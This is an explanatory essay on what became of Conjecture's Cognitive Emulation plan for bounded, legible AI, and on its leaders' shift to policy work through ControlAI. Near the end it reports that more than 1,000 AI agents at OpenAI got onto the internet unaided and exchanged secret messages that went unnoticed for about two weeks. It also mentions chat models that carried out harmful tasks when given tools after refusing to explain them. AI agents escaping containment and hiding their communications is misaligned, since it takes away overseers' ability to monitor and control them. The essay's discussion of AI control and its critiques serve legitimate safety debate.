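# What became of Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation agenda after 2023

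## What did Conjecture promise when it proposed Cognitive Emulation?

Cognitive Emulation, usually shortened to CoEm, is a plan for building AI systems whose abilities people can limit in advance, because the systems reason in steps that people can follow. The London company Conjecture proposed it in February 2023, declared itself "all in" on it a year later and published a software roadmap in December 2024. In March 2026 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the project was closing. Judging what happened in between depends on what Conjecture promised at the start, and the founding document is short and omits a lot.

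### The company before CoEm

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022 as a venture-backed for-profit company. In its founding announcement that April, Conjecture (2022) described the founders and early staff as mostly alumni of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that builds and releases open large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues. The company wanted to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Its early research included interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network do. Other early work treated LLMs as simulators, which can produce many different characters in text without having the goals of any of them. Conjecture kept its work private by default and published only what had passed an internal review.

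In Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the founders wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The interpretability team had argued that the basic units of a network might be geometric regions called polytopes rather than single neurons, but the founders rated the practical use of this idea as negligible. Their post on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers did not find it helpful. Money was limited, so the company decided to concentrate on a single unifying agenda, and three months later it announced Cognitive Emulation (CoEm).

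### Bounded instead of aligned

Conjecture announced the agenda in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) on 25 February. The LessWrong forum page *Conjecture (org)* credits the announcement to Leahy and Alfour. They set out to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.

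Bounding a system means being able to say, before running it, what it will not be able to do. This is a weaker requirement than aligning it, which means giving it the right goals. Leahy illustrated the difference in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* He said that an aligned system asked to shoot you in the foot would refuse and bring you flowers, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg.

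Conjecture offered CoEm as a stopgap and never claimed it would be safe in anyone's hands. Careful users would use bounded systems for hard research, including alignment research, to get through the dangerous period before anyone knew how to build something better. The company said it believed bounding was "far simpler" than alignment, and whether that belief is reasonable depends on where the bound comes from.

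### Where the bound comes from

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows why. The term covers most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture objected that AI developers usually get new abilities by adding Magic, in the form of more computing power and larger opaque networks, and find out afterwards what they have made. Its example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose users kept discovering abilities long after its release. Nobody can set reliable bounds on what a system will do without knowing everything it can already do.

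Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep a record of where it remained, but did not expect to eliminate it. It compared this approach to Rust, a programming language that by default protects programmers from certain memory errors. Programmers use the keyword "unsafe" to mark passages where they give up that protection, so readers know where to look for those errors.

Conjecture wanted to build a system whose workings people could understand. Its output had to match what a human mind would logically do, with nothing unaccounted for going on underneath, but a given step of reasoning could run on either a neural network or ordinary code. The word "emulation" can mislead because it suggests copying a brain, as with the economist Robin Hanson's "ems", which are simulations of physical human brains. People can trust an em to act like the original person if the scan is faithful,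 but the copy is as opaque as the brain was.

Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm would give the user a causal trace along with its output, such as a computer program. The trace would record which evidence and decisions led to the result, and the user could pick any step and ask what it rested on. An LLM will also explain itself on request, but it may give two different explanations if asked twice, and neither has to be connected to how it reached the answer.

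Conjecture argued that if people can follow a CoEm's reasoning, they can also bound what it can do. People have long experience of what humans can and cannot do, and laws and institutions are implicitly designed for people who stay within that range. That experience would also apply to a system that reasons only in steps a person could take. Conjecture's litmus test was that any scheme relying on humans should behave much as before if CoEms replaced them. Leahy's own version of the bound was that a CoEm could not invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented.

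Leahy offered an existence proof that serious work can proceed in such steps. No single person understands a whole laptop, but an unbroken chain of human explanations lies behind it, because thousands of engineers had to pass every idea to one another in words and diagrams. Greenberg objected that scientists often leap by intuition and build the argument afterwards. Leahy largely agreed, but answered that LLMs already capture most of the intuition needed, so they could be used at particular points inside an otherwise legible structure. His answer is plausible as a description of how scientists check each other's work, but it also puts the Magic back, inside a component that may be capable of much more than its step requires. The bound then depends on the rest of the system restricting that component to its step.

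A second difficulty is the number of helpers a CoEm could provide. Leahy pictured it giving its user something like a thousand helpers of ordinary ability, rather than one mind a thousand times smarter. Earlier in the same interview, he had said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war. The safety case therefore cannot rest on human-sized steps alone. It also depends on a CoEm not being an agent, meaning that it has no aims of its own and a person supplies them. Leahy acknowledged that someone could easily undo this guarantee by putting the system in a loop that keeps setting it new tasks and telling it to build nanotechnology.

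### The chess example

Conjecture summed this up by saying it wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." It did not develop the example, although chess shows fairly well what the bound would achieve.

Two game-playing programs can be equally strong. If the first is a network that taught itself by playing, and nobody can read its workings, its rating is a decent guide to how often it will beat a given opponent but a poor guide to how it will lose. The best evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, a network that plays at superhuman strength. Although the attacking programs did not play Go well, they won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders that nobody could have predicted from its strength. Human experts could learn the trick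 and use it without a computer's help, and the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

Suppose the second program picks a few candidate moves using patterns a chess teacher could name, looks three moves ahead along each, and drops the ones that lose material. Because its overseer knows how it works, they can predict, before ever seeing it fail, that it won't calculate a combination whose point appears on move eight. They can also guess which good moves it will overlook, since people have studied the ones humans overlook. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) lists several human tendencies of this kind: preferring to advance rather than retreat, favoring rules of thumb from chess clubs, and choosing captures and checks over quieter moves.

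Playing chess like a human is not enough to deliver what Conjecture promised. Maia is a family of chess networks that learn to predict the move a person would make. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Maia matched over half of human moves, even though a position offers more than 30 on average. It also showed most of the biases the researchers looked for, but no reluctance to retreat. Its descendants do better, and *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 is now the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, includes natural mistakes among the things such a model should capture. So chess already has machines with human strength and human errors. But *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind the moves. Nobody has written down why Maia plays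 the moves it does, and researchers have to test whether it still plays like a human in unfamiliar positions.

Maia-2, the middle generation, also differs from a CoEm, whose limit would have to lie in how the system works. Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes experiments that change this input while the network's weights stay fixed. The same network plays like a beginner or like a strong club player depending on this setting, so anyone who can change it can lift the limit.

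Engineers built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by hand and could explain how it searched, yet it played better than any person. Being understood does not make a system human-level, and CoEm needs to be both. When Greenberg raised Deep Blue, Leahy conceded that "no smarter than a human" was a bad way to put the goal and fell back on solving problems the way humans solve them. He thought a CoEm might well outperform people simply because it does not sleep. Conjecture noted in a footnote that Deep Blue took a lot of bespoke human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that learned by itself. The worry that CoEm could not compete starts with this comparison.

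### What the proposal left open

Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. The February 2023 post contains no architecture, training method, experiment or date, and its only test is replacing humans with CoEms.

*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, listed on LessWrong under the usernames Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, asked what the building blocks were, what a CoEm experiment would look like, and how many researchers would work on it. It also asked how Conjecture meant to minimize Magic, which the two writers considered central to the proposal but barely explained. Their hardest question was how understanding an AI would help predict its future abilities. Even if neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now but not what the same brain could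 do at thirty, and the post asked why a legible AI should be different. Conjecture had said that a CoEm's abilities would not suddenly shift, but had not given a method for ensuring this.

*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asked whether a CoEm is still at human level if it writes in seconds a text that would take a person hours. The question bears directly on the litmus test, because an office would change if half its staff answered every email instantly. The piece acknowledged that nobody could settle this until someone had built and tried a CoEm.

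A reply to the first set of questions, evidently from Conjecture, promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Another reader later asked whether it was still coming and got no answer in the thread. That July, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) filled some of the gaps by outlining an architecture and its design rules. Developers would build libraries of "AI macros", each doing one human-level task, on top of small models trained for specific purposes. They would use LLMs sparingly, keep a person in the loop, and avoid both autonomous agents and any single network optimized from input to final action. Conjecture also made a stronger promise than before, that developers should always have a clear overview of what the system can do and that users would have guarantees about what it will do and why. It did not describe what such a guarantee would look like or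 how an outsider might check one, and it still gave no date.

### What would count as delivery

Conjecture never wrote down criteria for success. The wording of Conjecture's February proposal supports four, and they are not especially demanding readings of it.

- A working system. Conjecture described CoEms made from "understandable, discoverable and implementable" parts and able to solve many useful problems, so a design document or a demonstration of one isolated step falls short.
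- A bound stated in advance. The company hoped to "predictively bound" its systems' capabilities, which means naming things the system will be unable to do before anyone runs it.
- A test of that bound. Someone has to try to push the system past its stated limit, or swap it in for people as the litmus test requires, and report what happened.
- Usefulness to others. Conjecture intended CoEms for deployment on real problems, alignment research above all, so people other than their builders should have been able to get work done with them.

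## What did Conjecture build after 2023, and where did CoEm go?

Conjecture committed more firmly to CoEm after announcing it. On 15 February 2024, Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that the company was "all in on CoEm". It had 20 people by then and was working with its first enterprise customers, whom he did not name. He dated the earliest ideas to late summer 2022 and said it had taken another year of incremental work to become certain of the direction.

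Leahy now described the goal as control, meaning that people know what an AI system can and cannot do, and that it does what they tell it and nothing else. He treated control as one part of alignment, a much harder problem that he said nobody had solved.

### Why one reliable step matters

The February post also gave a rough method. Conjecture would break a cognitive task into simple building blocks, get a mixture of LLMs and ordinary software to perform each block "with perfect accuracy", and then combine the blocks into larger tasks. It would do this with finetuning (training a finished model further on examples of a particular task), synthetic data (examples generated by a program or another model) and scaffolding (ordinary code that splits a task into steps for a model and passes results between them).

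Leahy admitted that a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but said it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time. He also claimed that a CoEm able to do a task once could repeat it any number of times without error.

Some arithmetic shows why a company would want to make that claim. If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently of one another, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. Small error rates add up quickly:

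| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right sounds dependable, yet it will spoil a hundred-step job nearly two times in three.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads one unusual date format will probably misread it on every invoice that uses it. Some errors are also recoverable. If ordinary code can recognize every bad result and ask the model again, and the second attempt fails independently of the first, a 99% step becomes a 99.99% step. The hundred-step job then succeeds 99% of the time with the same model. So scaffolding can achieve a lot if bad results can be recognized, which is easy when the answer has to be a valid date and hard when it is a summary that may have left out the important part.

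Leahy gave no error rates, so readers could not tell how close Conjecture's blocks were to perfect. Ordinary code can repeat a step more or less literally without fault. Showing that a neural network can do the same would require an argument covering every input it might receive, and the post did not include one.

Reliability is also different from the bound that Conjecture had promised in 2023. A system can process invoices perfectly while the language model inside it can still do many other things. Leahy argued that safety and commercial interests aligned, because businesses wanted a system that carries out instructions and not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He was probably right about what businesses wanted, but a customer with invoices to process has little reason to pay for evidence that the software could not also plan a cyberattack.

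### Tactics and CTAC

On 2 December 2024 the company published a much longer plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which proposed treating AI as a software problem. Leahy and Alfour used "cognitive software" to mean programs for instructions that one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but could not express in ordinary code.

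Conjecture compared current AI development to work on Oracle's database. According to an anonymous former employee, the database's code is so tangled that engineers run millions of tests after changing a single line. Conjecture considered AI worse off, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part at a time. AI developers run evaluations on a whole network, and a change that improves the score on one evaluation can lower the score on another without anyone knowing why.

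The roadmap had five phases, and the first was the least exotic. Conjecture's researchers had lost more time to database connections, logins and other plumbing than to flawed research ideas. The company therefore built Tactics, a hosted platform that handles the plumbing and lets a developer call a language model from a short program, or "tactic". Leahy and Alfour gave a one-line example:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

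The `$do` command sends the text in quotation marks to a language model. The program stores the answer as `selected_animal`, which later lines can use like any other value. Every tactic also becomes a web service that other programs can call. But nothing in the `$do` line restricts what the model can do, so it could still answer with a lizard.

The second phase was a language called CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics, which its makers placed halfway between a programming language and a way of writing prompts. They took inspiration from Ltac, the language that users of the proof assistant Coq write procedures in for building mathematical proofs. Leahy and Alfour singled out Ltac's "try" command, which attempts a step of a proof and, if the step fails, puts the whole proof back as it was. In most languages, a programmer would have to save and restore the state of the entire program by hand to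 do this.

A command like this would help with the compounding errors, since a program can safely retry a step only if the first attempt left no side effects. Leahy and Alfour did not say whether CTAC already had such a command. They also suggested a "reflect" command, which would let a system comment on the record of its recent steps, and a "reify" command, which would turn such a record into a reusable tactic. They called CTAC an early proof of concept and said it was far from complete.

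Three days later, Conjecture demonstrated the platform in *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* (Alfour, 2024), which includes the code for a browser game. Players start with earth, wind, fire and water, and combine words to try to reach "house" in as few moves as possible. The program checks that the player has already discovered both words, then prompts a language model for something in between and records the answer as a new word the player may use.

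Alfour also stored every answer in a database, so the next player to combine the same two words would get the same result. He did this partly because calling the model is slow and expensive, and partly because the model does not always give the same answer, which would be unfair to players. This is a small working example of a task that repeats "without fault", but the consistency comes from the database, which does not improve the quality of the answers.

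Alfour, who wrote the game, also stated that players are not supposed to use words they have not discovered. When Alfour tried to use one, the program rejected the attempt. Ordinary code enforces this limit on the player, so the test does not show what the model can do. The code has a small mistake. If the second word is missing, the error message names the first. Anyone who can read the program can find this mistake without running it, and Conjecture wanted AI in general to have that advantage.

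### From small programs to large systems

In the third phase, "horizontal scaling", developers would add many tasks of similar difficulty without losing track of the whole. Leahy and Alfour's example was Voyager, a research system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 controlled the game only through short JavaScript programs it wrote, called skills. The system built up a library of these skills, and later ones could call earlier ones.

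Voyager attracted Conjecture because it stored what it learned in files people could read, rather than in a neural network's weights. Leahy and Alfour imagined a similar system that would use a keyboard and mouse on an ordinary computer. They conceded that it would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing would limit what it might learn. But a person could review each program before it ran, pause it while it was running, or study the record afterwards. They also wanted automatic measures of how complicated the programs had become.

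Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that Voyager's library began with sensible skills such as `craftChest.js` and ended with ones like `catchFiveFishSafely.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. A competent programmer would write one mining skill with the ore and the number as inputs. A library full of near-duplicates is hard to oversee even if each file is easy to read, and they called preventing this the key problem of the phase.

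Even a tidy library would record only what the system has learned so far, while the next skill could be anything GPT-4 can write. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees had raised a similar problem in 2023 with their question about the two-year-old's brain.

The fourth phase came closest to answering them. "Vertical scaling" meant making individual parts capable of harder work where small programs are a poor fit, such as matching a writing style or doing something quickly. The usual solution is to train a network on data and see whether its scores improve. Leahy and Alfour wanted "deliberate teaching" instead. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model had learned it and how it interacted with the model's existing knowledge, and undo the change if the result was wrong.

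This is difficult if the model has already been trained on much of the internet, since nobody knows everything it learned there. The proposed remedy, which was speculative, was the "Empty Language Model". Developers would first train it only on patterns, without facts, and then add the facts an application needs one at a time. They would know both what information had gone into the model and what general lessons it had drawn from that information. Leahy and Alfour called knowledge of those lessons "cognitive provenance" and hoped it would make formal guarantees possible.

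Conjecture could not afford to build one, so its researchers worked on finetuning existing models, trying to predict how a model would generalize from the facts and instructions they taught it. They also tried to keep the model from learning unwanted things, such as human psychology from programmers' comments in code. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress and thought they knew how to finish the work, but they also called the research highly speculative.

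Conjecture could not afford the part of its roadmap that would have trained each neural component from scratch on only its own step. This mattered because such training is the most direct way to be sure that a component cannot do anything else. Finetuning, by contrast, starts from a model that already has abilities nobody has listed.

### CoEm as the last phase

CoEm was the fifth and final phase. Developers would write cognitive programs that imitate how people think, and scale them up until they could solve large human problems. Leahy and Alfour gave one milestone from mathematics, where mathematicians rely on proof techniques that they mostly pass on by word of mouth. A CoEm project would distill such intuitions until software could reuse them. Teachers and students would improve the system together, and the experts would learn from it as they built it.

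They said they had a lot more to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but left that for later. Critics had been asking about this part since the original proposal almost two years earlier.

CoEm's place in Conjecture's plans also changed. In February 2024, the company used the name for work it was already doing for customers. By December, it used the name for a distant goal, with scaffolding in the early phases of the plan and finetuning in the fourth. Leahy and Alfour warned that the real order was less linear than their map and said they had already done "a fair amount of work" on both of the last two phases, though they did not say what it consisted of. CoEm's later place in the plan therefore does not mean that work on it had stopped or had yet to begin.

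### What readers made of the roadmap

Leahy also posted the roadmap on LessWrong, where opinions differed widely. One reader summarized it as a plan to build useful systems by patching together calls to language models with small, well-tested tactics, in the hope that a robust theory would grow out of the experience. The reader asked how this would help with the standard problems of alignment, and thought it risky to leave the hard part until last.

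Leahy largely accepted the summary and said he was most confident in the first three phases. He hoped CoEm would make the standard problems irrelevant rather than solve them. He argued that developers who understand what they are building can decline to build anything whose behavior they cannot ensure, so they can avoid creating dangerous abilities by accident. He also expected people to stop talking about an AI's goals as they understood it better, just as someone who could construct an animal from its cell biology would not need psychology to predict its behavior.

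In the same reply, Leahy conceded that nobody has a general way to predict which tasks a given set of programming tools and neural components will be able to solve, a limitation that bears directly on the bound. He called this a vast unsolved question and did not expect an answer before P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, was solved. In the meantime, developers would have to use as much code as possible and restrict the neural parts as tightly as they could.

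But bounding a system requires that kind of prediction. Engineers can set a safe load for a particular bridge without a theory of all possible structures, so the concession does not rule out the project, but it makes it harder to accept Conjecture's 2023 claim that bounding was far simpler than alignment.

The reader also doubted the roadmap's claim that whatever makes AI beneficial will also make it safer, since developers often give up legibility to gain ability. Leahy answered that whether to make that trade was ultimately a political choice. The reader thought it unwise to rely on governments here, because the line between legible and illegible systems is blurry and the incentive to cross it is huge.

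Another reader liked the part about Voyager but feared the later phases would take too long and that someone less careful would build powerful AI first. Leahy replied that CoEm was already a "grubby engineering compromise", the minimum needed to do science at all. He said he would have planned something very different with an unlimited budget and 200 years.

The harshest comment called the essay a rant against AI-generated art and useful coding tools, from a company that used to focus on the risk of AI killing everyone. Leahy complained that the commenter had not engaged with the technical plan, which targeted the complexity that makes AI systems unpredictable. He had a point, but the commenter did too, because the essay spends a long time on social media, bad code and fake pictures of baby peacocks before it reaches the first phase of the plan.

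### The public record

Conjecture's site added little about CoEm between the two plans. Nine days after the February post, the company published a discussion about alignment between Alfour and Paul Christiano of the research group ARC, which had taken place in December 2022. On 13 December 2024, after the roadmap and Alfour's game, it published another tutorial, *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!* (Edwards, 2024), which showed how to make an animal-guessing game. The following April, the roadmap and the two tutorials were still the newest articles on Conjecture's home page.

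In August 2025 Conjecture was looking for new partners for Tactics, which its product page described as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". The company also offered to automate workflows for businesses "using Cognitive Emulation". It mentioned enterprise partners but didn't name them or give any results. A year later, five months after Leahy announced that the project was closing, the page with Alfour's tutorial still listed the December 2024 roadmap first under "Latest Articles".

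Outsiders could therefore try some of what Conjecture built, at least for a while. Tactics was in alpha, an early test stage, and Alfour called its documentation "a bit iffy", but he had used it to make a game that anyone could play. It is unclear whether Tactics still runs.

Outsiders had much less information about CoEm itself. Neither the February 2024 post nor the roadmap contains a benchmark score, an error rate, a customer's account of using the system, or a report of an attempt to push a CoEm past a stated limit. Conjecture's 2023 introduction, still online in August 2026, also reports no test of its guarantees. By contrast, the company's early research had produced technical posts that other researchers could examine, and LessWrong lists several, including *Re-Examining LayerNorm* and *Searching for Search*.

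Even so, Conjecture may well have built CoEm prototypes that nobody outside the company saw, and they may have worked. Its research was private by default, and companies often keep their work for customers confidential. Leahy and Alfour mentioned debugging tools that the company had built in-house but did not consider ready for release, including programs that analyze a network's internal activity to help fix prompts.

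Conjecture may have withheld its training methods for fear of helping competitors, but secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of a published test of a limit on what its system could do. The company could have named something the system would be unable to do, let outsiders try to make the system do it, and published the result without explaining how the system worked. A successful test would also have helped persuade the customers it was looking for, who needed "the highest levels of reliability and controllability guarantees", as Leahy put it in February 2024. Conjecture most likely had no result of this kind strong enough to advertise, though this is an inference from the absence of a published one.

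## How did its leaders come to put policy first?

Conjecture's leaders were working on policy as well as software by 2023, when the company was still explaining what a CoEm was. That year the company proposed ways for governments to restrict AI, and Andrea Miotti, who worked there on policy and governance, started a campaign group called ControlAI. Leahy moved to ControlAI in 2026.

### From Conjecture to ControlAI

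Conjecture's boldest policy proposal of 2023 was MAGIC, a single international institution with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Some people in AI safety had been advocating a very similar institution under the name "CERN for AGI", after the physics laboratory that European countries run together near Geneva.

That autumn the British government was preparing the first international AI Safety Summit. ControlAI campaigned for governments to halt AGI development. Leahy worked with the group and had an invitation to the summit. In October he told the Guardian he feared the meeting would fail to deal with systems more capable than people. He argued that the future would belong to such systems if nobody controlled them.

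The same month, Leahy and Alfour published an essay accusing people of lying when they would privately like AGI progress to stop but publicly ask for something milder because they think stopping it is impossible.

Their bluntness lost them some goodwill. A group affiliated with Conjecture, presumably ControlAI, ran advertisements against safety efforts it considered too timid. A critic on LessWrong objected that few people even in AI safety shared Conjecture's pessimism, and that a small minority should not take risks on everyone's behalf that most informed people consider bad. The critic asked Conjecture to test its assumptions and talk more with people who disagreed. The complaint is stronger against advertisements that attack other people's safety work than against a call for legislation, which legislators can reject.

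ControlAI's own pages don't describe Leahy as a co-founder, though some accounts do. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as founder and chief executive and names no co-founder. The biography in *Connor Leahy* credits Leahy with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture but not ControlAI, which would be an odd omission if he had co-founded it. He advised ControlAI before joining its staff.

ControlAI then turned to deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people. It wanted the law to cover the companies whose models and services make deepfakes possible, as well as the people who create them. In early 2024, TIME ran an interview with Leahy under a headline saying that to stop AI killing us, we should first regulate deepfakes. The link to extinction risk is indirect, but a government that had regulated deepfakes this way would have some practice in holding AI developers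 responsible.

### A Narrow Path

In October 2024 Miotti and three co-authors set out a complete policy plan, *A Narrow Path*. In its first phase, countries would pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to keep the ban in place despite rivalry between states. Scientists would only then work out how to build far more powerful AI that stays under human control, beginning with a science of what intelligence is and how to measure it.

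The first phase of *A Narrow Path* includes Conjecture's idea of a bound. It would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the computers they run on, and "unbounded" AIs, whose limits nobody can establish in advance. In February 2023, Conjecture had presented bounds as something its own engineers hoped to build. *A Narrow Path* would make them a legal requirement for every developer, although nobody had yet shown how to meet that requirement with a powerful general system.

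### The argument of The Compendium

*The Compendium* followed at the end of the same month. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues including Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi wrote it for readers who know nothing about AI.

They argue that AI progress depends much more on resources than on new insights, so whoever has enough money can keep going. Nobody, they say, has a formal theory of intelligence that would predict where this ends. They conclude that people have to rely on observation, and they see AI passing one human benchmark after another, faster than before.

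The argument depends most on its next step, which is that AI able to do everything a person can do at a computer can also do AI research, because people do AI research at computers. AI would then be improving AI, and the authors expect it to reach superintelligence quickly. They do not expect it to be malicious, but it could drive humans extinct while pursuing other goals, as humans have done to many species.

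They think making such a system safe would take billions or trillions of dollars and breakthroughs worthy of Nobel Prizes, and they suspect there is too little time. They consider current technical work inadequate. Much of it is what they call whack-a-mole fixes, which train a model not to show a bad behavior without removing whatever produces it. They are no more hopeful about letting advanced AI do the safety research, because checking its results would be like "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins".

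The authors blame the race on well-funded ideologues who believe AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. Big technology companies now back them, and the authors expect governments to do so soon. They also accuse the racers of co-opting much of the safety and governance work that might have restrained them. They therefore call for a political remedy, in which people oppose the ideology and build global institutions able to stop the race. They suggest that individual readers start by speaking publicly about the danger and raising it with family and friends.

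*The Compendium*'s own summary mentions neither CoEm nor bounded systems, although CoEm, with its steps that ordinary people could check, would have fitted naturally beside the preschoolers. Leahy discussed the document at length in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), ten days before his software roadmap came out. The episode's published list of topics does not include CoEm either, though a segment on the need for a science of intelligence may have touched on it.

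When two of Conjecture's founders summed up for the public what it would take to survive AI, they left out the company's main technical idea. They may have done so because they were writing for laypeople, and because advertising a company's product would have looked bad in a document that blames companies.

### What readers objected to

Readers on LessWrong found some factual errors in *The Compendium*. It compared the electricity used by AI data centers to the yearly consumption of 1,000 American households. A reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households. Another noticed that a comparison of training costs mixed up a small and a large version of the language model GPT-2. The authors conceded the second mistake and promised to check the first, though neither affects the argument.

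A more serious critic attacked the claim that powerful entities control weaker ones. The critic pointed out that most armies could overthrow their governments but seldom do. The critic also argued that a small man can drive an enormous truck because it has a cockpit, and that a powerful AI might have one too, especially as current models understand their instructions quite well. Other readers replied that coups are hard because officers have to coordinate and can report one another, whereas millions of copies of a single AI might act as one. That reply answers the point about armies but not the one about the truck. To answer the second point, the authors have to argue that nobody knows how to build such controls for a powerful AI. CoEm was, in effect, Conjecture's attempt to build them.

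One reader raised a better objection to the preschooler analogy, doubting that AI would jump from below human level to a million Einsteins. The reader thought it more likely that smart scientists would review the work of somewhat smarter ones, who would have to reveal their thinking as they went and behave well in a wide range of extreme tests. Whether this works depends on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research, and the summary gives little argument for its claim that this improvement will be quick.

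Readers also argued about the whack-a-mole charge. One said training a model to avoid bad behavior does generalize in practice. Another cited three studies in which chat models refused to explain how to do something harmful but did it when given the tools. The charge matters for Conjecture too, because its own researchers were finetuning existing models.

The call to action disappointed people who already worked in the field. One asked whether they should quit a good job to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. One author replied that they had cut a section on how this talking would add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get the point across in time. The author added that they had written mainly for newcomers, wanted experienced people to contact them directly, and meant to suggest bigger projects in the next version. Another reader wanted the introduction to admit how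 crazy the claim sounds to a layperson. The reply was that such hedging makes authors sound more uncertain and defensive than they are.

The most scornful reader said the governance chapter could pass for a manifesto for world domination. Fewer than a dozen people attended PauseAI's protests, another group that wants to halt AI development, and the reader saw no prospect of such people getting any of the chapter's proposals into law.

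### What ControlAI achieved with legislators

That prediction has held up poorly, at least on attention. According to ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, more than 100 lawmakers support the group's campaign in the British parliament. The House of Lords debated the risks of AI systems on 8 January 2026 and superintelligent AI on 29 January, and the briefing papers included the question of whether the development of such systems should stop. Miotti and ControlAI's Canadian representative, Samuel Buteau, testified to parliamentary committees in Ottawa in early 2026. ControlAI has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

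In the United States, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. Because the briefing count includes those given to staff, it is unclear how many legislators attended. The message count measures how many people the campaign reached, not how many politicians it persuaded.

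The group has also narrowed its aims and now says it supports only policies that address the extinction risk from superintelligence. It gives moratoriums on data centers as an example of a policy that does not. Its own campaign against deepfakes would probably not meet that standard either.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that comes close to what ControlAI wants. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence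 elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much of this is ControlAI's doing. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention the group. It focuses on recent accidents, especially one in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. An incident like that can prompt a senator to act without any briefing, although the briefings may have helped make politicians willing to consider a ban.

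### Was policy a precondition for CoEm, or its replacement?

Either CoEm had always needed governments to stop the race first, or policy gradually took its place.

The best evidence that CoEm depended on policy comes from a former intern who spent the summer of 2023 at Conjecture and wrote up the company's strategy as an exercise in arguing for it convincingly. Conjecture's staff commented on a draft before the intern published it some months later. In this account, CoEm was one part of a larger plan to counter the idea, which politicians had begun to believe, that companies will naturally build ever larger opaque models and add safety measures afterwards.

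Conjecture distrusted even safety evaluations for this reason. Outside groups that test new models might make them a little safer, but might also make the whole approach look safe enough. One reader disagreed, arguing that test results could be the best available evidence when asking a government for a pause.

Another reader asked how a CoEm could compete, since even if most companies switched to systems people can understand, some would stick with opaque ones and overtake them. The former intern answered that CoEm was not designed to compete. Safety researchers usually try to make their methods easy to adopt, so that companies in a race will still use them. CoEm was designed for a world where governments had already taken control of AI development and could prevent anyone from building something stronger and less safe elsewhere.

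Leahy and Alfour made a similar assumption in their roadmap of December 2024. Their plan works only if nobody tries to build superintelligence directly, and they referred readers to *A Narrow Path* for policies to prevent that. They also explained why lawmakers might want the kind of software Conjecture was building. Suppose an engineer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made users from an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who gave the order. When a neural network does the same thing, the company can blame the algorithm. Legible AI would let regulators hold somebody responsible, and companies would have a reason to pay for it if they were regulated.

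But policy does not seem to have always been a precondition. In February 2023, Conjecture was already worried about racing rivals, and it offered CoEm as a way to get through the dangerous period. That is hard to reconcile with a plan in which governments have to end the race before CoEm can succeed. A year later, Leahy argued that businesses would prefer a CoEm anyway. If he was right, CoEm might have spread without a ban. But he was also running a company that needed customers, so this argument may not reflect what he thought it would take to prevent a catastrophe.

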